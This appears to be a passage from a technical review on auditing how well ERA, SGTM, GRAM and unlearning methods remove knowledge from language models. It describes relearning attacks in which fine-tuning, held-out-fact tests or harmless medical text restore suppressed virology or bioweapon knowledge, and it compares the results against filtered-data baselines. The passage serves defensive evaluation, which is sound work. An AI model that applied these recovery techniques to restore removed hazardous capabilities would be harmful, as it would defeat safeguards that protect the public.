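Fine-tuning on a small fixed sample shows how much an attacker with little data could recover. The model soon starts to memorise the sample and its loss on other forget text rises again, so these tests report the lowest loss reached. Counting the fine-tuning steps needed to match an ordinary model's loss shows how much data full recovery takes. That count is less sensitive to small leaks because the model has to learn so much to reach that loss.

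An auditor can express the result as a head start. Let $N(\ell)$ be the number of forget tokens a model needs in fine-tuning before its forget loss falls to $\ell$. The head start of the ablated model is

$$h(\ell) = N_{\text{filtered}}(\ell) - N_{\text{ablated}}(\ell).$$

A positive value means that the ablated model reached the target loss with less data than the filtered one. Calculating it at several target losses is useful because an early advantage can disappear later in fine-tuning.

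The learning rate can decide the outcome. If it's too low, every model looks robust, and if it suits one model better than another, the comparison is unfair. An attacker would try several rates and keep the best, so the auditor should do the same for each model. Roland and colleagues used a quarter of the peak pretraining rate for their larger models. Shilov and colleagues don't list a fine-tuning learning rate among their hyperparameters, which makes their test harder to reproduce.

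The models also have to be about equally good at everything else. GRAM has a setting for the share of core batches that run with a random module switched on. When Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 on the children's stories, the compute ratio on deleted topics after fine-tuning fell from 0.90 to 0.83. At least some of this apparent improvement in removal probably came from a weaker model, because the core's own score with every module off also fell, from 0.98 to 0.79.

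Besides the filtered-data model, the test needs a model known to have hidden knowledge, such as an ordinary model treated with an unlearning method like RMU. If that model doesn't learn the removed knowledge faster than the filtered one, the test is too weak to detect leakage.

Some methods delete the region by setting its weights to zero, which can distort the relearning test. A hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero gets no gradient, so fine-tuning never changes it. "Full" fine-tuning then leaves out the region, while the filtered model can use all of its units. The region holds only 1.7% of the weights in SGTM's Wikipedia model, but a larger region could make relearning look slower than it would be for an attacker, who can give the deleted units new random values.

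### ERA after 64 stories

Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned each of their small models on 64 stories about trees and forests, then measured the loss on other such stories. When every forget story was labelled, filtering was the most resistant to relearning. RMU had produced the highest forget loss before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning removed most of the increase.

After fine-tuning, ERA's forget loss was higher than that of RMU, a method applied after ordinary training. However, the ERA model was worse in general, and after a correction for this, the two methods resisted relearning equally well.

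This is the result to expect from the audit of ERA's masks, which left the retained parameters plenty of opportunity to learn about trees.

Some of ERA's recovery may have come from regaining general language ability that the deletion had damaged, though. The model trained on retain stories for only a few steps after the deletion, and training on stories about trees also improves grammar. Fine-tuning on the 64 forget stories could therefore lower the forget loss even if the model had no hidden knowledge of trees. Tracking the loss on retain stories during the fine-tuning would show how much general language ability the model regained.

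Applying RMU to the ablated ERA model made it more resistant to relearning than either method did alone. When some labels were missing, ERA still outperformed filtering after fine-tuning. In that case, the filtered models had trained normally on the unlabelled tree stories, so they were no longer a leak-free reference.

### The virology model after two texts

The test on the larger model was much weaker. After deleting the region and repairing the model on web pages, Cloud and colleagues trained it for 20 steps on two texts from the hazardous-biology collection. At the best step, its loss was still higher than before the deletion, by 0.182 on other texts from that collection and by 0.032 on web pages. Its typical probability for the correct next token was therefore 17% lower on biology but only 3% lower on web pages.

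The repair had used about 4 million tokens of web text, but if each biology text filled one sequence of 1,024 tokens, the model saw only about 2,000 different tokens of biology, repeated 20 times. It would be surprising if biology had recovered as well as web text, whatever the retained parameters contained.

The researchers accepted this objection and changed the test. They retrained the ablated model on its ordinary training mixture, which contained some of the biology texts, and repeated this 12 times with different data. If the deletion had no specific effect on virology, they expected the losses on web pages and biology to recover at roughly the same rate. The loss on web pages returned almost to its original value, but the loss on biology stayed about 0.1 above its original value.

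The revised test is fairer, but the mixture was still mostly web text, so the model was trained more on web pages than on biology. Neither version includes a filtered model that went through the same retraining. The remaining gap of 0.1 is evidence that the deletion removed something specific to biology, but it can't show whether the retained parameters held more biology knowledge than they should.

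### SGTM against two filters

In the most demanding test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of their Wikipedia models on equal parts biology and other text until the loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

| Model | Steps to the ordinary model's biology loss | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model treated with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
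| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM after ablation | 350 | 92 million |

The paper emphasises that the SGTM model took seven times as long as the RMU model to relearn biology. This comparison mainly shows that the test can detect hidden biology when there is a lot of it. The RMU model had learned biology in the ordinary way, and the unlearning was a light edit of 250 steps with a batch size of 4, which changed only the MLP weights in three of the 16 blocks. The RMU model therefore had a head start of 72 million tokens over the weak filter's model.

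Only the comparison with the filtered models bears on leakage. SGTM relearned biology no faster than the strictly filtered model, and it needed 7 million more tokens than the weakly filtered one. Its retained weights therefore contained little that helped it relearn biology beyond what a filtered model also had. All three models needed a lot of retraining, since 92 million tokens is about two thirds of the biology in the training set.

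The test could still have missed a small leak. The step counts are all multiples of 25, so 325 and 350 may be consecutive measurements. Twenty-five steps use about 6.5 million biology tokens, or nearly 5% of the forget set. If the retained weights had learned as much as an ordinary model learns from 5% of the biology articles, their head start would be about 25 steps.

### Matching for general ability

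SGTM's model was also somewhat worse than the filtered models at general knowledge, and a worse model may relearn more slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped early, when these were about as good as SGTM's model at general knowledge or slightly worse. They stopped the model trained with the weak filter after 8,500 of 9,689 steps and the one trained with the strict filter after 8,000.

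SGTM now reached the ordinary model's biology loss in about the same number of steps as the weak filter. Its biology loss stayed above the strict filter's for roughly the first 100 steps, compared with 150 in the original test. General weakness therefore can't explain most of its resistance to relearning.

The shape of the relearning curve is more informative than its endpoint. The SGTM model's biology loss started higher than that of the model trained with the weak filter, fell faster at first, and then followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SGTM had removed some aspects of biology only superficially, making them easy to recover. They add that the loss stayed high well into fine-tuning, which suggests that much of the other biology knowledge was gone.

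The superficial part isn't necessarily leakage. SGTM's curve came down to meet the weak filter's but, according to the paper, didn't drop below it. So SGTM's model quickly regained only ability that the weak filter's model had from the start. The ablated model seems to have lost the use of some biology that it could have learned from articles not labelled as biology, and a little fine-tuning restored it. RMU's model also recovered quickly, but it went on to overtake the filtered models by a wide margin.

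The control weakens a different claim, that SGTM beat the weak filter in the ablation test because its region had absorbed biology from medical and chemical articles. If it had, the ablated model should have had to relearn that biology and should have stayed behind the weak filter's model for longer. The two curves merged, so much of SGTM's advantage was probably temporary. Against someone willing to fine-tune the model, SGTM protects about as well as the weak filter.

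(A model with a higher loss also tends to improve faster simply because the easiest gains come first. Some of SGTM's early speed may mean no more than that.)

The strict filter is harder to use as a reference here because its model lacked both the biology in the medical and chemical articles and the legitimate background knowledge that makes biology easier to learn. Either difference could explain why SGTM lost its lead over the strict filter.

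### GRAM on a small budget

Roland and colleagues measured compute ratios on the deleted topics before and after fine-tuning. The table shows their results for the children's stories. The last two rows are from the sweep over how often auxiliary batches update the core.

| Model | After removal | After fine-tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
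| Frozen core with adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| GRAM, core never updated on auxiliary batches | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| GRAM, core always updated on auxiliary batches | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.08 |

Fine-tuning raised the filtered model's score by 0.09. That model had no knowledge to recover, so the gain came from new learning. GRAM's score rose by the same amount. Without the filtered model for comparison, a reader might mistake GRAM's gain for recovered hidden knowledge.

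The score for MaxEnt, the unlearning method, rose by 0.14 and ended almost level with an ordinary model's. This is consistent with MaxEnt having hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, but each of its two scores has a margin of error of 0.05 or 0.06, so the stories alone are not strong evidence.

An auditor who looked only at the rise in score would have passed the model in the last row, the leakiest in the sweep. When every auxiliary batch updated the core, the core learned a lot about the deleted topics, yet fine-tuning raised its score no more than it raised the sealed core's. The leaked knowledge was already visible in the score of 0.89 before fine-tuning, so little hidden knowledge was left to recover. Comparing the final score with the filtered model's reveals both visible and hidden leakage.

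The 800-million-parameter model was retrained on 512 sequences from each deleted domain, which is about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the domain's original training data. Retraining lasted up to 200 passes over the sample and stopped when the loss on other text from the domain no longer improved. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering and the frozen core with adapters, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. MaxEnt was a strong baseline because Roland and colleagues had run it for 2,000 steps and tuned its settings separately for each combination of capabilities.

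They say this budget models a limited attacker, and they expect even filtered models to recover partly when an attacker has much more data or compute. The budget is tiny next to the 92 million biology tokens in SGTM's test. GRAM's test shows how much a small sample can restore, while SGTM's shows how far a model is from full recovery.

The fixed budget also makes the results across model sizes harder to interpret. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, fine-tuning changed the score less and less, for both filtering and GRAM. But the training data grew with the models, while the fine-tuning sample stayed at half a million tokens, which is 22% of a domain's training data for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues give this shrinking share as one reason to expect the trend. An attacker with the same fraction of the data at every size might not find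 large models any harder to restore.

A similar effect may occur as the number of modules grows. Roland and colleagues divided the same amount of auxiliary data among 4 to 20 topics, and the scores after fine-tuning rose with the number of topics, staying between 0.71 and 0.84. With more topics, each had less data, so a sample of fixed size would be a larger share of a topic's data.

The half-labelled GRAM model would be a particularly good subject for a relearning test because half of the restricted text had updated its core without a mask. The scores Roland and colleagues discuss for it come from the model as the deletion left it.

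### Training on some facts and testing on others

All of these tests measure the loss on forget text that wasn't in the fine-tuning data, so memorizing that data can't explain the recovery. But the model could still be learning the facts for the first time during fine-tuning. Virology papers repeat one another's facts, so fine-tuning on 500 of them will lower a model's loss on the next one even if it had no virology knowledge at the start.

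Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge still in the model or teaches it again. Playing the attacker, they fine-tuned the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost. They then tested the model on other facts from the same set that can't be inferred from the first group. One person's date of birth, for example, gives no clue to another's. If the model's answers on the second group improve to well above guessing, the knowledge must have been in the weights already.

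Fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The unlearning methods had evidently made the facts hard to retrieve without removing most of them.

The network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a second fact has its own early weight, also equal to 1, but shares the later weight $v$. Ten steps of training on the first fact raise $v$ from 0 to 0.65, and the answer to the second fact also rises to 0.65, although no training example included that fact. In the model that had learned nothing, the second answer reaches only 0.03.

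In the same example, the test would miss the remaining knowledge if every fact had its own later weight. Training on one fact would not restore the others, so the model would fail on the second group even though its early weights still encoded all the answers. The test easily detects a method that suppresses a whole subject through a few shared weights, but it may not detect scattered leaks in a routed model, because each missed paper could have left its facts in different places. A high score is therefore strong evidence of leakage, but a low score is weaker evidence of confinement.

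The studies of ERA, SGTM and GRAM don't report a test of this kind, and nobody seems to have published one for any other routed model. A developer could build one into a training run fairly easily by inventing a few thousand facts, such as the properties of viruses that don't exist, and scattering them through the forget set before training, with labels on only some of the documents. After the deletion, the developer would fine-tune the model on half the invented facts and ask it about the other half.

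No other text contains these facts, so a filtered model could only guess, and with four possible answers to each question it would be right 25% of the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ablated model scores 31% on 1,000 held-out questions and scored 85% before the deletion. The margin of error is about 3 points, so 31% would be clear evidence of leakage. The 6 points above guessing are a tenth of the gap between guessing and the full model. Comparing facts from labelled and unlabelled documents would then show whether the facts leaked through the masks or because of missing labels.

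The invented facts have to be added during pretraining. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust when models learned the facts in a separate round of fine-tuning, so facts added later could give false reassurance. Nothing in ordinary biology supports invented facts, so a test that uses them can't measure how much real virology a model could piece together from legitimate sources.

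### Recovery from harmless text

Removed knowledge can return without further training on the forget data. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on small sets of loosely related public text. Medical articles made one model produce harmful knowledge about biological weapons again, and general information about the Harry Potter books led another to reproduce passages it had memorised.

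Retraining on harmless text is a useful addition to an audit because such text teaches little of the forbidden subject. If general medical articles lower an ablated model's virology loss much more than a filtered model's, they have probably restored access to knowledge that was still in the ablated model. The comparison with the filtered model is still necessary because medical articles do teach some virology.

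Relearning also matters to developers who aren't concerned about attackers, because almost every language model is trained further before release to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how this training would affect a GRAM model, and that it could either reinforce or weaken the separation. An auditor should therefore repeat the ablation and relearning tests on the finished model.

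### How far a filtered model can resist

Models trained on filtered data are the benchmark in all these comparisons, and they also resist relearning at a larger scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data without material related to biological threats. The models showed substantial resistance to fine-tuning on such material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

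If a routed model of that size recovered after 10 million tokens, it could look robust when compared only with RMU, but comparing it with the filtered reference would reveal a large leak. Researchers have run full recovery tests only on much smaller routed models, such as SGTM's, which has 254 million parameters.

A model with no head start in relearning can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found this weakness in filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share it. A relearning test doesn't measure it, because the model can use information in the prompt without storing it in its weights.
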